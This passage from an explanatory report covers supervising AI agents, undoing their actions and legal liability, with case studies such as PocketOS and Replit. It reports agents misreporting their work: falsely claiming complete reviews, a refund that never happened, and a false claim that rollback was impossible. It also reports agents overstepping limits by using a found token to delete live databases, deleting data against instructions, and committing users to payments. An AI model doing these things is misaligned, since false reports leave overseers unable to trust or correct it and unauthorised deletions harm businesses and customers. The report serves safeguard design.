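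The rule also assumes that stepping in fixes every error that would otherwise last. If it fixes only a share r of them, the supervisor should step in when r × (1 − q) × W exceeds I. For the average error in the table, r has to be above about 66 percent. In Dokme and colleagues' tests, telling an agent that it had made a mistake was nearly useless. Even a full repair plan raised GPT-6.1-sol's correction rate only from 21 to 43 percent, so it helped fix roughly 28 percent of the errors that would otherwise have remained. A supervisor who can't do better than that should leave small errors alone, or make repairs directly instead of giving advice.

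### When an agent should ask

An agent can also prevent an error by asking a question before it acts. The same rule applies if q is the chance that the agent's guess is right, W is the harm from a wrong guess and I is the burden of interrupting the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an agent that works in much this way, acting if it is fairly sure what the user wants or if the user could easily correct it afterwards, and otherwise asking. In one test it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for an agent trained to ask questions, and did so with about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked.

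Ordinary agents are much worse at judging when to ask. The 300 programming and database tasks in *HiL-Bench* each lack three to five pieces of information that the agent can get only by asking. Models passed 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide when to ask. The pass rate is a strict measure because an agent has to find every gap to pass. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it asked about only 61 percent of the gaps, and nearly half its questions didn't address a gap. Agents can learn to do better, though. A smaller model rewarded for relevant questions improved both its questions and its pass rate.

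It also matters when an agent receives missing information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different points in the run. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded 40 percent of the time, where success meant at least one good result in three tries. The rate rose to 78 percent when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50 percent when they learned it 30 percent of the way through. Details about which data to use stayed helpful until about halfway. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because a wrong goal affects everything the agent does next.

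In a separate test, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where the first two asked questions, the first one came about halfway through on average, which is late for a question about the goal.

An agent can't ask everything at the start, however. In *HiL-Bench*, Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it could only read the task. The mail-order agent could have asked at the start whether to merge or delete records, but it had to read the father's and son's records before it could ask about them.

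Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models played users who phrased the same tasks in different ways. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions, but only 24 percent were about something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its average score on these requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. In about 60 percent of the cases where the rephrasing lowered a model's score, better questions wouldn't have helped, because the agent had worked on what the user asked for and still got it wrong.

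Success rates can also hide bad judgement about when to ask the user for clarification. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 23 runs in which a model called Terra picked the item the user wanted. In 20 of them, Terra made its choice while the request was still ambiguous. In ordinary use, the same habit would sometimes produce the wrong item.

Agents do ask questions in everyday work. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Another 13 percent were to clarify a vague request, and 11 percent were to get approval. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

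### Whether an agent's report can trigger a check

Several 2026 studies show that agents don't reliably report their problems, so a supervisor with many agents would miss some problems by looking only at the runs where an agent reports one.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the records to see which files they had opened. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Four in five of those incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the planted defects,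 compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

The researchers chose large sets of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates will be lower on easier work. The agent admitted a gap in 152 runs in these tests, and those admissions were worth acting on. Only 366 of the other 988 runs had covered every file, so the lack of an admission was little evidence that the work was complete.

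Agents' reports during a run can be wrong too. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of reports that falsely described the work as complete rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that customer service agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks. In one example, an agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was only 3 percent. This suggests that independent checks help, although telecom was the only area that allowed them and may differ in other ways.

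Having a second language model read the record did not solve the problem. The best of the five models tested as judges scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83.

In Dokme and colleagues' customer-service tests, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74 percent of runs without a repair plan, while no other model did so in more than 6 percent. With a plan, some weaker models often admitted the error but seldom fixed it. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, acknowledged it in 61 percent of runs and never corrected it. Such an admission is still useful if someone reads it and can make the repair.

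More honest reporting wouldn't have helped the mail-order company, because nothing in the agent's record contradicted its statement that it had removed 1,140 duplicates. The company could have found the problem without relying on the agent's report by counting the deleted customers who had recent orders.

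## What can be undone, and who did the repair in recorded incidents

Nobody at the mail-order company learned of the deletion until the next morning. How much that delay matters depends on what someone can still reverse. If the agent had only archived the sixty records, an administrator could restore them in minutes. If it deleted them and a good backup exists, the repair takes hours. Without a backup, the company has to ask the sixty customers for their details again, if it can identify them.

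### Three kinds of action

An action is reversible if someone can put everything back as it was. It is compensable if that is impossible but a further action, such as a refund, can make up for the difference at a predictable cost. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action fully reversible only if someone has a complete record of the earlier state, the principal can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An ordinary activity log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

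| Action | Class | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a customer record | Reversible | Somebody restores it before dispatch needs it |
| Edit a shared document | Reversible | A copy exists and nobody has acted on the new text |
| Charge a card twice | Compensable | The company refunds the money and covers any bank fees |
| Book a hotel room | Compensable, then irreversible | The deadline for free cancellation |
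| Email a private file to a stranger | Irreversible | Deleting the message doesn't remove what the stranger has read |
| Delete the only copy of a record | Irreversible | Nothing is left to restore from |

Researchers disagree about whether a sent message can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as compensable, because a second message can cancel it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats every sent email as irreversible, because the agent's software can't restore the earlier state by itself. How much a correction helps depends more on what the message said than on how it was sent. A correction repairs most of the harm from a wrong delivery date, but it does nothing for a customer whose medical details went to a neighbour.

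People can classify the same actions differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can call, using five classes, and rated 115 of the tools irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The reviewed ratings matched the drafts for 75 tools and were more serious for 67 of the other 73. Some of the mismatches came from different assumptions about who could do the repair and who might already have seen the change.

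A deployer also can't tell from a tool's name whether its action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in the version of Safari they tested. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Before letting an agent close tabs freely, a deployer would have to test whether text can be recovered from the forms its staff use.

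### Saved states and rollback

A rollback needs a saved state to return to. Software can save a new one after each step, so a rollback loses one step instead of the whole run.

Rollback used to be slow. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reported a 14.5 percent overhead, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves only what has changed since the last copy. In tests on coding tasks where the agent tried many alternatives, it cut saving and restoring from 39 to 51 percent of the run time down to 1 or 2 percent. For files on one machine, slowness is no longer much of a reason to go without rollback, but it is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing effects on the outside world were rarer still.

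A rollback also erases any good work done since, as it would in the mail-order company's table. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the original, which erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only what the agent changed. It kept the colleague's work in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

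A merge could restore the mail-order company's sixty missing customer records without losing the new ones. But if one of those customers had found their account missing and registered again with a new address, someone would have to decide which record to keep.

Restoring files does not undo anything the agent has already sent out of the machine, and it can cause a second mistake. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent returned to a state saved before it made a payment can make the payment again. Because a language model rarely writes the same request twice in exactly the same form, the payment service may treat the second request as new.

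### Staging before commit

With staging, an agent works as usual, but the real files stay as they were until a person or program commits the agent's changes.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer on the user's computer until the user accepts or rejects them. It shows the agent what each command did to the files and lets the agent return to an earlier point. In a test of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job and the agent left it in place, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as before, and the user was interrupted less.

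Agents did very badly in other studies at noticing errors that raised no alarm. The YoloFS result suggests that this is partly because of what the software shows them, since with YoloFS each command came with a list of the files it had changed. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the size of the improvement.

Staging also gives people more time to check. In the earlier calculation, reading the mail-order deletion list the next morning was worth only $4. If the company staged the deletion until noon, the records would still be live when someone read the list, and the same reading would be worth $36. Staging only delays the loss of files by a few hours for people who accept whole sets of changes unread.

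Undoing an action outside the user's computer requires the other party's cooperation. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services treat an agent's requests as tentative. For example, an airline would hold a seat and charge for it only when the agent confirms the whole trip. Without confirmation, the hold would expire. The proposal leaves open how long a hold should last. An agent may work for hours, and the airline can't sell the seat in the meantime.

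*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that delays whatever effects it can until the rest of the task is complete, and blocks irreversible actions until then. In the paper's tests, no irreversible action ran early, provided that someone had classified it correctly. A wrong label in a registry like Waghmare and Sufi's would let an irreversible action run too soon.

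### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, data disappears from view at once, but the system keeps it until a deadline. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the cloud company Railway, describes a version in which a customer who deletes a project or storage volume can cancel the deletion from the website within 48 hours.

Someone has to notice the damage before it becomes permanent. In the reports of damaged files collected for the YoloFS study that made the timing clear, 83 percent of users noticed the harm immediately and 10 percent noticed later. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion made at six on Friday evening becomes final at six on Sunday evening, before most people are back at work, so a company that closes at weekends needs a longer delay.

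Delayed deletion covers only the commands that somebody built it for. Railway's delay applies to whole projects and volumes, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent tells the database directly to empty a table. Deleted data also becomes unavailable during the delay. If the mail-order agent had deleted the sixty customers' records this way, the company could have restored them easily the next morning, but dispatch would still have had no addresses to print at dawn.

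### Undoing steps in reverse order

Many tasks pass through several outside systems, and no single saved copy covers them all. *POLAR* (2026) traces a method for undoing such tasks to a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, who called it a saga. The method splits a long job into small steps and pairs each one with another step that cancels it.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, adapted the method for AI agents. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a car. Before the run, someone pairs each booking tool with its cancellation tool. During the run, the software logs every call and its result, such as the flight's confirmation number. When the car booking fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative. If nothing works, it reads the log backwards, cancels the hotel and then the flight with the stored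 confirmation numbers, and tells the agent what it has done. The sequence matters when one step relies on another. For example, an agent that opened a customer account and placed an order in it should cancel the order before closing the account.

The main appeal is that the language model doesn't have to plan the clean-up. An earlier system, *SagaLLM* (2025), also runs compensating actions in order of dependency, but relies more on a model to plan them. Perera and colleagues had to repair its code before they could test it. In one test, after they removed its spending limit, it got stuck replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. Compensating actions can go wrong like any other action.

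Their own system was unreliable on the hardest task, booking flights for three people when the third booking always failed. It properly cancelled the first two bookings in two of three runs, compared with one for SagaLLM and none for agents without such help. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, no system managed it in three attempts. There were too few runs to show much about which system is best, but none of the systems could safely work unattended on a task like that.

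The design makes the risky assumption that a tool is harmless if the software finds no other tool to reverse its effects. This works for a tool that displays text on the screen, but after sending an email, the agent would report a complete clean-up with the message still in somebody's inbox. *Task-State Governance* takes the safer course of marking, on an undo screen, the effects that can't be reversed automatically.

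The method also depends on knowing whether a step happened, and the confirmation can get lost. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 for a renewal and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) staged this fault in 12 business tasks. Agents completed 84 percent of runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation went missing, they completed 47 percent of the runs they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again produced a duplicate in 53 percent of trials.

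The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so the service can recognise the repeat and ignore it. Agents recovered every time in the three of twelve tasks where the service checked these keys. Most of the runs used small models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably do better overall, though Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial models. Even a better model can't tell whether a payment went through if the service offers no way to find out, and *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) makes this point about outside tools in general. The paper also describes a different limit, in which an agent buys a non-refundable ticket shortly before the rest of the trip falls through. The agent knows exactly what happened but can't undo the purchase.

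### Narrow access and backups out of reach

Giving an agent only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege, also reduces how much anyone will have to undo. In practice, each job gets its own credential (a password or token) that works on one system, allows only a few operations, and expires when the job should be over. Railway's connection for AI agents works partly like this. The user picks which projects the agent may reach, the tokens expire quickly, and none stay on the user's disk.

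Expiring credentials won't help against a mistake that takes seconds, and an agent may still find a credential with broader access in a file. Some jobs also need dangerous access. For example, an agent that removes duplicates needs permission to delete data.

The other precaution is a backup that the agent can't access with its credentials. A copy on the same storage volume or under the same account may be deleted along with the original. This happened in 2024, with no AI agent involved, when Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund's copies in more than one region didn't protect it, but a backup with a different company did. Even a separate backup lacks any changes made since the last copy, may not work, and can't undo a leak of information.

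### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On a Friday afternoon, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test copy of the system when a credential didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

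PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Crane didn't know it could also delete data, and complained that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. In the post, Abdelwahab lists some that did exist, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so somebody at PocketOS noticed almost at once, but by then it was too late to stop anything. The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

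Railway recovered the data, though reports conflict on this. Many later accounts rely on Crane's Saturday post, written when Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible. On Sunday, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Railway also said that the customer was running again "with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that both sides confirmed the recovery. The 30-minute figure in some stories is also correct, but it is counted from when Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane, more than a day after the deletion.

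Railway restored the database from copies it keeps elsewhere in case of disaster. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on the website, so Crane had good reason to think they were gone. By Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, the deletion was never fully reversible for PocketOS, because only Railway could reverse it. Recovering the database on Sunday also didn't make up for the time people lost on Saturday.

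Crane blamed Cursor for safeguards that didn't work and Railway for deleting data without asking for confirmation. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions, but also an old route into Railway's system that lacked the 48-hour delay, which Railway has since added. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement.

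Crane's post had drawn millions of views, and other Railway customers may not get the same rescue. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had accidentally deleted data cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same. A reply said nothing was possible without the customer's own backups. In an undated thread, *Database Recovery*, Railway's support bot told another customer that the company doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. The disaster copies evidently exist, but access to them seems to be a favour rather than part of the service.

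### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been building an app with Replit's AI agent for nine days when the agent deleted a live database of business contacts. Lemkin had told it to change nothing.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. In his next post on the subject, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack quotes documentation that describes rollbacks as including database changes, so anyone could have checked the agent's answer. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss would have become permanent, even though one command could reverse it.

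Accounts differ on who made the repair. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data manually, while a Fast Company article, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Lemkin's own post fits Fortune's account better, although Replit built the rollback function.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause. Replit began separating the databases that customers use for development from their live ones. Until then, the agent had access to both, and only Lemkin's instruction to leave things alone protected the live data.

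### Amazon and TV4

The December 2025 outage that Amazon's cloud business blamed on human error is harder to reconstruct, because the details come from unnamed employees who spoke to the Financial Times and from Amazon, which disputes their account. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the employees, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said engineers had let the agent work without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

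Amazon attributes the event to user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. The company says the event was brief and affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It adds that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. That is true of the permissions, but it leaves out the agent's choice to delete the environment. The user was also an Amazon employee working with Amazon's own agent, so blaming the user rather than the agent still leaves the blame within Amazon.

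An AI agent appears to have been wrongly blamed in a Swedish case from October 2026. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated a newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4's account is better supported, because a named executive stood behind it and the company has little to gain by admitting to a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but the show has to be edited again for 2027.

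The case probably doesn't belong in a count of AI accidents, but it is a useful comparison. A person ran the wrong command without a working backup and lost hundreds of days of editing.

| | PocketOS | Replit | Amazon | TV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted the access? | PocketOS, with a token that Railway made too powerful | Replit, by not separating live data | Amazon, through a misconfigured role | Unclear |
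| Who noticed? | PocketOS, within ten minutes | Lemkin | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who stopped it? | Nobody | Nobody | Unclear | Nobody |
| Who restored what? | PocketOS rebuilt bookings; Railway restored the database | Lemkin restored the database with Replit's function | Unclear | Editors are recutting the show |
| Who bore the loss? | Rental businesses, their customers and PocketOS | Lemkin, with a refund promised | Amazon and users of the spending tool | TV4 and the production company |
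| Whom did each party blame? | Crane: Cursor and Railway. Railway: the customer's agent and token, and its own old route | Lemkin and Masad: Replit | Amazon: user error. Employees: unsupervised use of the agent | First sources: an AI agent. TV4: human error and a failed backup |

At PocketOS and Replit, the principal noticed the damage but could recover the data only because another company had kept a copy. This is a reason against making whoever delegates solely responsible for catching and repairing mistakes. Storing the token more carefully and keeping a separate backup would have helped Crane a great deal, but watching the agent would not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. The company that runs the storage can best slow deletion down, and it can make that change once for all its customers.

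Agents' reports are no more reliable after the damage than before it. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. Cursor's agent wrote a long confession that Crane treated as evidence, though it may not describe the real cause. An owner who has just lost data should get the facts from logs and the provider, and try the restore function whatever the agent says.

### Accidents that leave no report

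Four incidents can show how a repair went, but not how often agents cause damage or how often people manage to undo it. The 290 reports in the YoloFS study can't establish those rates either. Of the cases where recovery was known, 40 percent involved some permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair.

Those shares probably make agents look more destructive than they are, because someone who fixes a mistake with one command has little reason to report it. Suppose agents damage files 1,000 times and 50 of the losses are permanent. If users report 10 of the permanent losses and 15 of the other 950, then 40 percent of the reports describe a permanent loss, though only 5 percent of the accidents caused one. The bias can also go the other way, because a company that loses customer data may prefer not to disclose it.

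Claude Code appears 97 times in the same reports, Codex 61 times and Cursor 37 times. Ranking the products by safety would also require knowing how many people use each one and for how long. The researchers found 205 of the reports in public software issue trackers, so products with busy trackers will appear more often.

Public incident databases have the same gaps and some of their own. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss" among the results, although the database was restored within days. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page has an entry on the same case that relies on press reports. Anyone using such entries to count permanent losses would wrongly include this case. If TV4 is right, relying on the first Swedish headlines would also inflate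 a count of AI accidents, because the accident they reported involved no AI.

Companies that sell agents or host data know more, but they choose what to publish. Amazon said no customer enquired about the outage, but some may have waited for the tool to come back without writing in. Crane's post lists earlier accidents with Cursor, which Crane gathered from forums and articles just after losing a database. Investigators could follow up both accounts, but neither gives a rate.

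Delayed deletion could provide better data. Railway could record a near miss each time a customer cancels a deletion within the 48 hours, and note whether a person or an agent requested the deletion. Publishing that count with the total number of deletions would show how often agents delete things people wanted to keep, and how often somebody notices in time.

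## Who answers in law for the harm

One accident can raise several separate legal questions, and the answers can differ. A customer whose parcel never arrived wants to know whom to sue. The mail-order company wants to know whether it can recover from the agent's builder what it pays out. A regulator may want to know whether anybody had a duty to watch the agent before the records disappeared. The company could owe its customers money and have no claim against the builder, even if the builder made the worse mistake.

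Courts have ruled on very few accidents involving AI agents, so lawyers mostly argue from older rules about employees, contracts and faulty products. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, a June 2026 article in the trade publication PYMNTS, called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open".

### Employers and their employees

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a shift, the driver's employer usually has to pay damages, even if it chose and trained the driver well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, because the employer answers for somebody else's wrong. It covers only what employees do within the scope of their jobs. A driver who stops for coffee on the route has made a detour and is still at work, but one who takes the van to the seaside for the day is on a "frolic", and the employer generally doesn't have to pay.

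Vicarious liability applies to AI agents only by analogy. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and in law software can't owe or breach a duty of care. The exception for a frolic also fits badly, because it describes an employee who leaves the job for personal reasons.

A company can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising someone, as when it hires a driver without checking for a licence. This rule concerns human agents, but it is easier to extend to AI agents because the fault is the company's own. Ordinary negligence law alone may be enough. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that everyone in California is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A company that carelessly gives software the power to delete its records could break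 that rule whether or not the software resembles an employee.

US judges sometimes decide what ordinary care requires by using a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size. The earlier calculation for the mail-order company was similar. Reading the deletion list cost $10 and saved $36 on average, so a judge could reasonably find that the company was careless to skip it. Judges rarely have such exact figures and use the test only as a guide, but a log showing that a supervisor approved 1,140 deletions in ten seconds would be weak evidence that the company took care.

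### Naming the goal and choosing the means

Lawyers and commentators disagree about how far a principal should answer for methods it didn't choose. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders hold that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports their argument that a company would be liable for its human writers' inaccuracies, so it shouldn't escape liability by replacing those writers with AI. This approach places liability on the party that chose to delegate and hoped to gain from it. An injured person can usually identify that party.

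Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that a user who gives an agent only a goal often shouldn't be liable for the harm it causes. Yao borrows the control test, which US courts use to distinguish employees from independent contractors. A principal who controls how the work is done, as well as what it should achieve, is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs. Someone who hires a plumber to fix a leak and leaves the method to them generally isn't liable for careless plumbing. In Yao's view, a user who types "arrange a speaking slot" is more like the plumber's customer. If the agent then picks a harmful method, Yao thinks the developer or deployer that let it act without adequate limits should be liable.

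Yao tests the idea on a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

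If principals answer for whatever they set in motion, Heyneman is responsible for the sponsorship, because he let the agent negotiate for him and went to bed. Yao would have a court first read the agent's log to check whether a person had set an overall goal, whether the agent's steps connected that goal to the harmful act, and whether the act was within the agent's permissions. The court would also check whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary, such as by making a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation.

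The sponsorship was a way to get into Davos, so Yao would apply the control test. Heyneman hadn't chosen or approved it, and the builder or deployer could be liable for failing to cap spending or require confirmation. He would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts or make payments freely. If the agent had dropped his goal and pursued an unrelated one, Yao would call it a frolic and hold the developer strictly liable, meaning liable even without proof of carelessness.

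The comparison with a contractor is imperfect because an AI agent has no money to pay damages. When a plumber floods the flat below, the neighbour can sue the plumber, who probably has insurance. Yao puts the developer in the agent's place, which is a bit like letting the neighbour sue whoever trained the plumber. That may still be fair, since the developer could have added a spending cap. But this argument is about who could have prevented the loss, and it doesn't follow from the control test.

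Under US agency law, courts also consider whether the principal had the right to control the work, even if the principal never used it. A user who can read every message and stop the agent at any time has a good deal of control. If courts looked only at the control users exercised, a user who wrote detailed instructions could be liable where one who typed one line and stopped watching was not. Yao partly guards against this by letting a court increase the share of liability for a user who knowingly switched the agent to an autonomous mode.

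An outsider would also find Yao's approach hard to use. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom and hadn't read the post. Yao would decide the operator's liability by how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The maintainer could hardly know either of these things before choosing whom to sue.

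It would be simpler to let outsiders claim from the principal, and let the principal recover from the builder if a missing safeguard caused the loss. Yao's questions about the log would be useful in the second dispute, where both parties have access to it. This works only if the principal can afford to pay the outsider and the builder's terms let the principal recover the money.

### Contracts that an agent makes

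Whether the Davos organisers could have enforced the sponsorship is a question of contract law. The US had rules on "electronic agents" long before language models. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew about or reviewed its terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't be denied legal effect just because an electronic agent was involved, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

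That condition is easy to apply to a program that reorders paper whenever stock falls below ten boxes, because its owner chose the rule, but much harder to apply when an agent accepts a sponsorship that its user never mentioned. A court might borrow the idea of apparent authority and ask whether Heyneman had given the businessman good reason to believe that the agent could commit his money.

The 1999 act also covers some mistakes. Someone who accidentally orders 100 boxes instead of 10 from a company's automated system can cancel if the system had no way to correct the error and they act promptly. The rule protects people who make a mistake when dealing with somebody else's program, so it doesn't help the family in Wagman's example, whose own agent booked the wrong weekend.

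### Companies that blamed the software

The best-known ruling on a company's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduction after booking, which the airline didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. It described the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", according to a BBC report that the California committee quotes.

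The tribunal disagreed. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that it awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The airline had also argued that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy, but customers don't have to check one part of a website against another, according to Business Law Today's summary of the decision.

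Two law professors at the University of Ottawa had expected this result, having argued that the principal is responsible when an AI agent "goes rogue". The tribunal's reasoning is narrower. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Air Canada compared the chatbot to an agent or servant, as in vicarious liability cases, and the tribunal didn't accept the argument. It held the airline liable for its own carelessness, which leaves open whether a company that took reasonable care would be liable for a wrong answer. The decision also doesn't bind courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information.

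The Regional Court of Munich went further in June 2026 and held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, and the court treated them as "the defendant's own statements", as Heaton reports. Schneier (2026) adds in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected Google's defence that users could check the claims themselves. Google had both built the system and offered it to the public, so the court didn't have to divide liability between a builder and a deployer.

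Courts expect more checking from professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case that Yao also discusses, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge sanctioned them for failing to act as gatekeepers and for standing by the citations after others had questioned them. An employee who approves an agent's work as part of the job may be in a position more like the lawyers' than Moffatt's.

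US regulators also seem unwilling to let companies blame an agent. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Commentators also often mention Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. That dispute is mainly about whether Amazon can keep the agent off its site, so it may not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

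### California's AB 316

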